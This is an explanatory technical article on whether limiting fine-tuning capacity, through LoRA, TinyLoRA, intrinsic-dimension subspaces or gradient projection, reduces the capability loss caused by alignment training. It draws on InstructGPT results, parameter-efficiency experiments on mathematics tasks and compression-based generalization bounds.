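# Does restricting fine-tuning capacity reduce the alignment tax, and why?

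## The alignment tax and the ways to restrict fine-tuning

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. This stage, pretraining, sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and refuse harmful requests. This second stage, alignment training, can weaken or remove abilities the model had before. The alignment tax is the resulting loss of measured capability, compared with the same model before alignment training.

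Alignment training often allows every weight to change. If the new behaviour needs only a small change, any further change may damage the model's existing abilities for no benefit. The obvious remedy is to limit how much training can change the model. Several methods do this, although the best known were designed to save memory and storage. Whether they also lower the alignment tax depends partly on how the tax is measured.

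In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave "alignment tax" its usual meaning in language model research, which is that aligned models might perform worse than raw ones. Their simplest alignment method changed no weights. They put a long prompt before each question, containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and tested the models with and without it. They scored alignment on about 200 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and capability on Python programming problems, among other tests. The smaller models programmed worse with the prompt. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights) programmed better, so their alignment tax on this test was negative. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage,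 the prompt slightly lowered scores regardless of model size.

### Three methods of alignment training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models supply good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that score well. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training maximises

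E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the model at the start of this stage. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of the first have moved from those of the second, and β sets the price of that movement.

Rafailov and colleagues then showed that one can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers, a preferred one y_w and a dispreferred one y_l, and minimises

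−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the dispreferred one. Only the difference counts, so training can also lower the loss by making the dispreferred answer very improbable and leaving the preferred one where it was. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

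### Measuring the tax

The best-known early figures come from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on 33,000 and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. However, reinforcement learning without pretraining text left the model well below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Mixing in updates on pretraining text during that stage recovered most of the lost performance.

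| Benchmark (175B model, worked examples in the prompt) | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

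The recovery depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 and recovered only to 15.23. Ouyang and colleagues cared about such losses because a high alignment tax gives developers a motive to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the measurement as a formula. If Φ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, then

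tax = Φ(model before alignment) − Φ(model after alignment)

and a separate safety score stands beside it. The formula is simple, but "before alignment" is open to interpretation. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with GPT-3 itself. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared theirs with the model after instruction tuning and before RLHF, which leaves out any loss that the instruction tuning caused. In InstructGPT's translation scores, that choice of baseline would hide a drop of almost five points.

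Scoring can also mislead. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a model of about four billion parameters with a form of DPO and tested it on structured tasks about company filings. One task was to extract a company's ticker, a section number and a date. Partway through training, average accuracy was 61.6% under exact-match scoring but 98.8% when answers such as "1" for "Item 1" counted as correct, so the apparent collapse was a change of format. By the end of training, the model had lost 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 on writing calls to software tools and 30 on sorting queries into five categories. The average loss, about 11 points, is far from the loss on any one task.

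### Full fine-tuning and its restrictions

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and lets training change every one of them. For GPT-3, each new task then needs its own set of 175 billion values. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid that expense. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a product of two thin matrices that it adds to W:

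W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the added matrix can act in, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts at zero, so W′ equals W at the first step.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 matrix can change all 16,777,216 of its values. LoRA at r = 16 trains 131,072 values, or 0.78% as many: 4096 × 16 in B and 16 × 4096 in A. Only 130,816 of these are independent, because different pairs of B and A can give the same product. The share for a whole model can be smaller, since LoRA need not be applied to every matrix. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites 37.7 million trained values for GPT-3, about 0.02% of the model, with results on the new tasks comparable to full fine-tuning. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350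 gigabytes.

LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move together, but its low-rank update is not sparse. The product BA generally has no zero entries, so adding it to W changes practically all 16.8 million weights.

A sparse mask instead leaves selected individual weights trainable and freezes the others. A mask with 131,072 free entries has as many trainable values as LoRA at rank 16, but its update can have full rank. Changing only the 4096 diagonal entries is enough for an update of rank 4096.

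Freezing whole layers is a cruder restriction. Hu and colleagues report one baseline that trains only the last two layers of GPT-2, and another that trains only the biases, the constants that a network adds after each multiplication. In RoBERTa-base, a small language model, the biases make up 0.1 million of the 125 million values. Training them alone gave an average score of 85.2 on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. These scores measure how well the model learned the new tasks, not what it forgot.

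Random subspaces are mainly a research tool. The researcher draws a random matrix P, keeps it fixed, and trains only a short vector z, so the weights are always θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights. The length of z is the number of trained values, so researchers can vary it to measure how few parameters fine-tuning needs.

Another approach restricts the direction of an update but leaves almost all of its freedom in place. Sun and colleagues compute the gradient (the direction of steepest change) of the model's error on a few small sets of general data, such as reasoning and coding problems. They then remove the part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. A few such data sets rule out only a few of the billions of possible directions. When they applied this to SFT followed by DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gain over their benchmarks rose from 33.98% to 42.74%.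 That average combines safety and general ability, so it does not isolate the tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* applies a similar projection to reinforcement learning.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Three claims make up the hypothesis that restricting fine-tuning lowers the alignment tax by preventing unnecessary changes. Here, "trainable degrees of freedom" means the number of independent values that fine-tuning can set.

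1. Alignment needs few trainable degrees of freedom.
2. Full fine-tuning uses more of them than alignment needs.
3. The surplus causes the loss of capability.

Even if experiments showed that alignment requires only a small change to the weights and that full fine-tuning makes a large one, they would not establish that the extra change causes the alignment tax. The extra change may be harmless, because weights can move without changing the model's answers on old tasks. A large update would then do the same damage as a small one.

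It is also possible that the necessary part of the update does the harm. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometry in which this is easy to see. Young treats the model's internal state at one layer as a point in a space of d dimensions, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. The tax rate is

τ = ‖P_C v*‖²

the squared length of the part of the safety direction v* (itself of length 1) that lies within the space C of capability directions. It runs from 0, where safety and capability are independent, to 1.

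Suppose there is one capability, and its direction has an overlap of −0.5 with the safety direction, so that τ = 0.25. Moving the internal state one unit along the safety direction raises safety by 1 and lowers capability by 0.5. The tax appears even though this update uses a single direction and has no surplus. (With an overlap of +0.5, the tax rate would still be 0.25 but capability would rise, because squaring the overlap keeps its strength and drops its sign.) If the state can also move in a second direction, a step of the same length can increase safety without reducing capability. Young's formula gives a safety gain of √(1 − τ), about 0.87. In this example the extra freedom makes it possible to avoid the tax, and a tight restriction could remove that option.

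The same framework also offers an argument for low rank. If a capability points in a random direction, an update of rank 8 in 4096 dimensions disturbs it by 8/4096 on average, or about 0.2%. This argument holds only if capabilities do lie at random relative to the update. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt that, because it found that the subspaces which amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour in five open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Young's results are theorems about an idealised, linear model, so they establish that this kind of failure is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

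Finally, the loss may come from the content of the training data. Sun and colleagues study interference between updates, but they also list other contributors: the choice of data, a badly specified objective, a poorly set threshold for refusing, the optimizer's settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. Training fewer weights removes none of these. Yuan trained only 0.034% of a model's parameters, using LoRA at rank 8 in 8 of its 32 layers, and the model still lost 30 points on sorting queries. That task calls for a bare label, while most of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical prose. Yuan notes this pattern without claiming that it caused the loss. Training so few parameters did not prevent the loss, though full fine-tuning, which Yuan did not run for comparison, might have lost more.

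### Comparing at equal alignment

The less fine-tuning changes a model, the less of its existing ability the model usually loses. In the extreme case, zero training steps produce no tax, but also no alignment. A lower tax under LoRA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much alignment the model gained. Lin and colleagues found that as RLHF went on, the reward rose while performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. LoRA reduced the tax in their experiments, but it also reduced the reward.

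The fair test compares capability at the same level of alignment. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the tax this way, as the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target. The invented capability scores below show why this matters. They compare full fine-tuning with two imaginary LoRA outcomes at each level of alignment.

| Alignment score (invented) | Capability, full fine-tuning | Capability, LoRA, outcome A | Capability, LoRA, outcome B |
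|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (before training) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| 70 | 66 | 66 | 68 |
| 80 | 62 | not reached | 67 |

Comparing only the ends of the runs can overstate LoRA's benefit. In outcome A, the LoRA model finishes with a tax of 4 points and the fully fine-tuned model with a tax of 8. But full fine-tuning also scored 66 when its alignment was 70. Stopping it there would have given the same result as LoRA, so the restriction gained nothing. In outcome B, LoRA reaches an alignment of 80 with a tax of 3 points, compared with 8 for full fine-tuning, so the restriction does reduce the tax, by 5 points.

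Each column of the table is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best capability a method reaches at each level of alignment. To draw one from real data, a researcher has to try several learning rates, training lengths and ranks, since a single badly chosen setting can make either method look worse than it is. The models also need to be the same size, because in the earlier work that Canale reviews, RLHF lowered the general scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Where one curve stops short, as in outcome A, the methods can't be compared at higher levels of alignment, and the shortfall is itself a disadvantage of restriction.

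InstructGPT comes close to a real example of this comparison. Adding pretraining text restored most of the lost benchmark scores and made little difference to how often the contractors preferred the model's answers. Training could change every weight in both versions, so the tax can fall at roughly equal alignment without a reduction in the number of trainable values. Surplus freedom may still cause the tax, because the pretraining text may have helped by constraining changes that the preference data left open.

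## How few trainable parameters a new behaviour needs

The claim that alignment needs few trainable degrees of freedom is the easiest of the three to test, because testing it does not require measuring the alignment tax. Researchers progressively restrict fine-tuning and record how tight the restriction is when the model can no longer learn the new task. Most have used text classification or mathematics problems, so their results apply to alignment only as far as learning alignment resembles learning those tasks.

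### Intrinsic dimension

The standard measurement, intrinsic dimension, comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018), which explains it with a toy problem. The problem is to find a list of 1,000 numbers in which the first 100 sum to 1, the second 100 sum to 2, and so on, up to 10. A solution has to satisfy only these ten conditions, so it can change in 990 independent directions and still be a solution. The intrinsic dimension is the total number of dimensions minus the dimension of the set of solutions, here 1,000 − 990 = 10.

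Calculating the number exactly is intractable for a neural network, so Li and colleagues estimate it with the random subspaces described in the previous section. The weights are θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the D starting weights and z has d entries. They train only z, starting from zero, and compare the result with a network in which all D weights were trained. If it falls short of 90% of that network's performance, they start again with a larger d.

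The estimate is the smallest d that reaches the 90% mark. To see why this works, suppose the solutions form a line in three-dimensional space. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss it, but a random plane through that point will almost certainly cross it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. The same reasoning holds for any flat set of solutions, but if the set is curved, a subspace of the right size may still miss it.

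The 90% mark is a convention. Li and colleagues first tried to require full performance, but the estimates varied widely and could come close to D when the unrestricted network was very well tuned. The last 10% of performance can therefore require far more trainable parameters than the first 90%.

On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights reached the target accuracy with only 750 trained values, 0.4% as many. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on 20 networks. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the estimated number of trained values needed varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the same problem.

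The task made a much larger difference. One network needed about 750 values to learn the true labels of the digits. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the network had to memorise the label of each of the 50,000 images, it needed 190,000 values. Among control tasks, balancing a pole took 4 values, making a simulated humanoid walk took 700, and playing the video game Pong from the screen image took 6,000.

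All of these networks started from random weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large, storing an ordinary random matrix with 1,000 columns would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured substitute that a computer can apply without storing it. They also used a few of the trained values to adjust how strongly the update affected each layer. Their estimates below are for MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

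| Model | MRPC (about 3,700 examples) | QQP (about 363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but it reached 90% of its full fine-tuning performance on MRPC with about 200 trainable parameters. Reaching the same level on QQP took fewer than four times as many, although QQP has about a hundred times as many training examples.

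The 90% mark is more lenient than it sounds for classification tasks. In an example from Aghajanyan and colleagues, full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, so the mark is 76.5%. If there are two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%. A model at the mark has therefore made about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing (26.5 of 35 points).

Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that better pretraining reduces the number of values a task needs. They pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured six tasks every 10,000 updates. The estimates fell steadily as pretraining went on, and at every stage harder tasks needed more values than easier ones. Across many kinds of existing models, larger ones tended to need fewer values on MRPC. That comparison is less clean because the models also differed in their pretraining, and a matched series would have cost too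 much to train. Aghajanyan and colleagues read z as a description of the task in terms of what the pretrained model can already do. A more capable model allows a shorter description, which brings guarantees about new data that the next section covers.

Random directions also require more parameters than necessary. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) instead takes its directions from a record of the network's own training, which reduces the number needed by about a factor of ten. The random-subspace figure is therefore an upper bound. Part of the reduction is only apparent, though, because the chosen directions already contain information about the task that isn't included in the count of trained values. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the estimate depends on the tolerance and the optimizer, since training can fail to find a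 solution that the subspace contains.

### Thirteen trained values

LoRA cannot match such small numbers. Even at rank 1 it trains about 3 million values in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a smaller version, TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts in each. TinyLoRA keeps only the top r directions (r = 2 in the main experiments) and freezes them. Each P is a frozen random r × r matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Weight matrices can share them, so the whole model may have as few as one trained value.

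TinyLoRA restricts which updates training can reach, but the few values it trains can still change the weights a lot. The update to each matrix has a rank of at most 2 but, like LoRA's, it alters practically every weight there. The formula also doesn't limit how large v can grow, and the update acts along the directions in which W is already strongest.

Morris and colleagues trained Alibaba's instruction-following model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (RL) in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. They rewarded only correct final answers. At each update size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged the results for each over three random seeds, and kept the best. They also ran SFT at the same sizes.

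| Trained values | RL, accuracy on GSM8K | SFT, accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen values at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes. SFT worked best with updates of at least a million values.

Morris and colleagues explain the gap by what the model has to learn under each method. SFT trains the model to reproduce every word of an example answer, including phrasing that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In RL, the only outside information is whether each answer is marked correct or incorrect. Features that make answers correct are consistently associated with the mark, while accidental features average out. This resembles the MNIST result, where learning a rule from true labels took few trainable parameters and memorising shuffled labels took many. The explanation is still a hypothesis. The SFT answers in these experiments also came from outside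 the model, and Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own answers might give different results. The section on output drift covers whether RL also forgets less than SFT.

### What the gain is measured against

In their comparison of RL with SFT, Morris and colleagues report 76% accuracy for the untrained model, so training 13 values added 15 points. In a second experiment, they trained on harder problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, one of the six, the score rose from 88.2% untrained to 91.8% with 13 values, a gain of only 3.6 points. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists a score of 91.6% for the same Instruct model as released. Against that baseline, the 13 values would have added only 0.2 points.

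The averages over the six benchmarks look more impressive. The average score is 40.3 without training, 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore achieves about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieves 87%.

However, Morris and colleagues took the first and last of these numbers from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. That version has only been pretrained, whereas Morris and colleagues label their rows as the Instruct version. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) later tested both versions, without further training, on the same six benchmarks, so we can see how much the difference matters. The averages in its two rows below are simple means of the six reported scores.

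| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, untrained (Zeng and colleagues) | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| Base, untrained (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 88.0 | 64.0 | 40.6 |
| Instruct, untrained (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 91.7 | 75.4 | 51.4 |
| 13 trained values, labelled Instruct (Morris and colleagues) | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 trained values, labelled Instruct (Morris and colleagues) | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
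| Base, full fine-tuning (Zeng and colleagues) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

If the trained model was Qwen Instruct, as labelled, then it did no better with 13 trained values than it does without them, and most of the apparent gain comes from comparing two versions of Qwen. The gain is real if Morris and colleagues trained the base model instead. Test conditions differ between the studies, so a difference of a point or two means little.

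The 76% baseline is harder to account for. The prompt or the rule for checking answers can greatly affect a score, and an untrained model's correct answers may be marked wrong because of their format. In that case, some of the 15-point gain would come from learning the answer format.

Kulkarni and colleagues also repeated the training itself, on ten models. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training four values with GRPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.9 points, and training 256 values raised it by 16.9. That is more than half of the 28.5-point gain from LoRA with 81 million values.

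These scores come from sampled answers, in which the model picks each next word at random according to its probabilities. The gain is much smaller under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable word. The untrained base model scored 43.5% on MATH-500 with sampling and 64.0% with greedy decoding. Training 256 values raised the sampled score to about 60%, still below the untrained model's greedy score, and raised the greedy score by only 3.1 points. The small update seems mainly to have made the model more consistent in giving answers it already favoured.

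The effect also varies greatly between models. Training four values or fewer changed the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing however many values were trained, because its developers had already trained it with RL. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained values as Qwen to perform equally well. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It found that Qwen2.5 models could complete questions from older mathematics benchmarks after seeing only the beginning, but had no consistent advantage over other models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. If a model has practically memorised a benchmark,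 a tiny update that helps it recall what it memorised will appear to have taught it mathematics.

### What a tiny update can change

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K, and that training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Tina*, where they used ordinary LoRA to apply RL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. Their best version solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 7 for the starting model. The best fully fine-tuned model they tested also solved 13. They propose that LoRA quickly adapts the model to the reasoning format that RL rewards and leaves most of its knowledge unchanged.

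In one experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced RL with a search method that tests candidate values of v and scores the results. Training two values this way raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K by 27.3 points, from 41.5%. Before training, the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and part of the gain came from suppressing this loop. Two trained values are therefore plausibly enough to remove a single unwanted behaviour.

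Not all RL fits the view that training only makes existing answers more likely. Zeng and colleagues trained every weight of Mistral-Small-24B and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained model stayed at least 13 points ahead of the untrained one. If training had only made existing answers more likely, the gap should have closed as the number of attempts grew. The study did not restrict the update, so it is unknown how many trainable parameters such a gain needs.

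### LoRA from rank 1 to rank 512

In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) studied the conditions under which LoRA learns a new task as well as full fine-tuning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and tried a range of learning rates for every setting. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

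In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab ran the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen's pretraining data is known to help with mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what the model learned from RL. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave the same result, with almost identical learning curves for full fine-tuning and LoRA at different ranks.

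Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from a count of the available information. The argument runs as follows:

- The model writes an answer and receives one reward at the end. If the reward only marks the answer as right or wrong, it carries at most one bit.
- Training on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits.
- LoRA at rank 1 has about 3 million trained values in Llama-3.1-8B, almost ten times as many values as there are bits to store.

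The one-bit figure assumes a policy-gradient method, which strengthens or weakens a whole answer according to its reward. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could learn more from each attempt. A reward with more levels also carries more information, roughly the logarithm of the number of levels. But a model that never earns a reward learns nothing, however many attempts it makes.

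The number of bits that RL supplies limits how much a model can learn from it, but a task may require far fewer. In the GSM8K experiment by Morris and colleagues, the model answered 7,500 problems four times each in each of three passes, giving 90,000 answers. At up to one bit per answer, RL could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, while the 13 trained parameters held 208 bits.

SFT supplies far more information than right-or-wrong marks, because every word of an example answer carries information. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token, a token being a word or part of a word. Memorising 10,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each, for example, would take about 10 million bits, whereas right-or-wrong marks on the same number of answers would supply 10,000. According to earlier work that Thinking Machines Lab cites, a network can store about two bits per parameter,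 so a rank-1 LoRA could hold roughly 6 million bits. Learning what the answers have in common should take less than memorising them, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much less.

The SFT experiments followed this pattern. Thinking Machines Lab trained on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. It measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the example answers better. The loss fell at nearly the same rate with high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. With lower ranks, it kept pace at first, then continued to fall, but more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the slowdown as a sign that the adapter, the set of added LoRA matrices, has run out of capacity.

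How well LoRA works depends on where the trained values are as well as how many there are. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately and contain most of the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA at rank 256 on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than LoRA at rank 128 on the MLP layers alone, although the two train similar numbers of values (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Adding LoRA on the attention layers to the MLP-only version brought no further benefit.

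The second concerns batch size, the number of examples averaged over in each training step. On a subset of 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab think the likely cause is that training a product of two matrices behaves differently from training a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem may be easy to avoid. Still, having too few trainable parameters is not always the reason LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning.

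### Mathematics and alignment

Almost all of the very small parameter counts in this section come from tasks other than alignment. Aghajanyan and colleagues used text classification. The RL experiments of Morris, Kulkarni, Wang and Thinking Machines Lab used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and Morris and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. None of these experiments trained a model to refuse harmful requests or to match human preferences.

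The clearest exception is Tulu3, since following instructions is part of what developers mean by alignment. Low-rank adapters ran out of capacity on it because the training was supervised. An adapter that matches full fine-tuning on such data can be large. At rank 256 on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA trains 0.70 billion parameters, almost 9% of the model's size.

RLHF has more in common with the mathematics experiments, because the reward model gives each answer a single score. If that score had 256 distinguishable levels, it would carry at most 8 bits, and one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage would supply at most 248,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter could store that much. This extrapolates from the argument about mathematics and concerns only storage. The argument applies less directly to DPO. A judgement between two answers is one bit, but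 DPO changes the probabilities of two complete answers, which may not have come from the model being trained. SFT does the same with one answer.

Even if alignment needed only a few hundred trained values, we still wouldn't know whether a larger update does harm. Li and colleagues counted a direction as redundant if moving along it did not hurt performance on the new task, so intrinsic dimension does not measure the effect on old abilities. Zeng and colleagues trained every weight of their models on mathematics and still reported strong results on general tests of instruction following, knowledge and science, so an unrestricted update is not necessarily destructive.

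## Compression bounds: what a short update guarantees

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but noticeably worse on new examples of the same kind. An update of a few hundred bits can overfit only slightly, because it cannot store the incidental details of thousands of examples. Compression bounds turn this intuition into a numerical guarantee, but only for the kind of data used for fine-tuning.

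### Why a short description limits overfitting

Suppose training can end in only two possible updates. Either could, by luck, score better on 7,500 training problems than it would on new ones. In a sample that large, a lucky gain of more than two points is rare, and with two possible updates it has only two chances to occur. With 2^1,000,000 possible updates, some may score almost perfectly on the sample by luck, and training will tend to find them because it favours high scores.

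The proof follows the same reasoning. Before looking at the training examples, someone lists the possible updates and gives each a b-bit code, so the list has at most 2^b entries. The proof assumes that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution and that each answer is either right or wrong.

1. Take one update from the list. Its error rate on the training examples is an average of n independent outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
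2. The probability that this happens to at least one update on the list is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2^b · e^(−2nt²).
3. Setting that sum equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the bound:

gap ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds for every update on the list at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. The limit is below 1 only if the update takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. It guarantees a gap within 10 percentage points only if the update takes at most about one bit for every 35 examples.

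*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a more general version that replaces b ln 2 with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight assigned to update h before anyone sees the data. Updates that seem likely in advance can then have shorter codes. When codes vary in length, each must also mark where it ends, which adds about 2 ln b to b ln 2.

### Thirteen values and three million

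The table applies the formula to three updates from the previous section, with 7,500 training problems and δ = 0.05.

| Update, at 16 bits per value | Bits | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, 13 values | 208 | 9.9 |
| TinyLoRA, 120 values | 1,920 | 29.8 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, 3 million values | 48,000,000 | 4,710 |

If the 13-value model solves 91% of its training problems, it should solve at least about 81% of new ones, a gap of at most 9.9 points. With a variable-length code, the maximum gap would be 10.3 points. The bound for rank-1 LoRA is vacuous, meaning it gives no information, because it exceeds 100 points, the largest gap possible. Lowering it to 10 points would take about 1.7 billion training problems.

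A vacuous bound is not evidence of overfitting. In the mathematics experiments, LoRA with millions of values and full fine-tuning both did well on unseen problems. The formula guarantees that an update will carry over to new data only when the update is very short, so it doesn't explain why much longer ones often do too.

### What has to be fixed in advance

The proof requires a list of updates that does not depend on the training sample. TinyLoRA's 13 values identify an update only together with the base model and the frozen matrices. The model and matrices can be any size without adding bits to the update's description, provided nobody used the sample to produce them.

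If the pretraining text contained all 7,500 problems with their answers, a one-bit update could switch the model from solving problems to reciting answers. The model would score 100% in training, and the formula would put the gap at no more than 1.6 points, yet the model might fail on every new problem. This is a concern for the 13-value result because Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

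Some choices made during training also add to b. If a researcher tries eight sets of random matrices and keeps the one with the best training score, the description needs three more bits to specify which one. Trying seven learning rates adds no bits, because the learning rate only affects which update on the list training reaches.

### From compressed networks to intrinsic dimension

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, applied this reasoning to networks whose training had not been restricted at all. Their theorem starts with a trained classifier f and looks for a simpler classifier g that gives nearly the same outputs on every training example. If g has q parameters, each with r possible values, and there are m training examples, then with high probability

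error of g on new data ≤ margin error of f in training + O(√(q log r / m))

The margin error counts an answer as wrong unless the correct label scores higher than the others by enough that the small differences between f and g cannot change the result. The O(…) leaves out a constant factor. Since q log r is, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to write down g, this is the same kind of bound as before.

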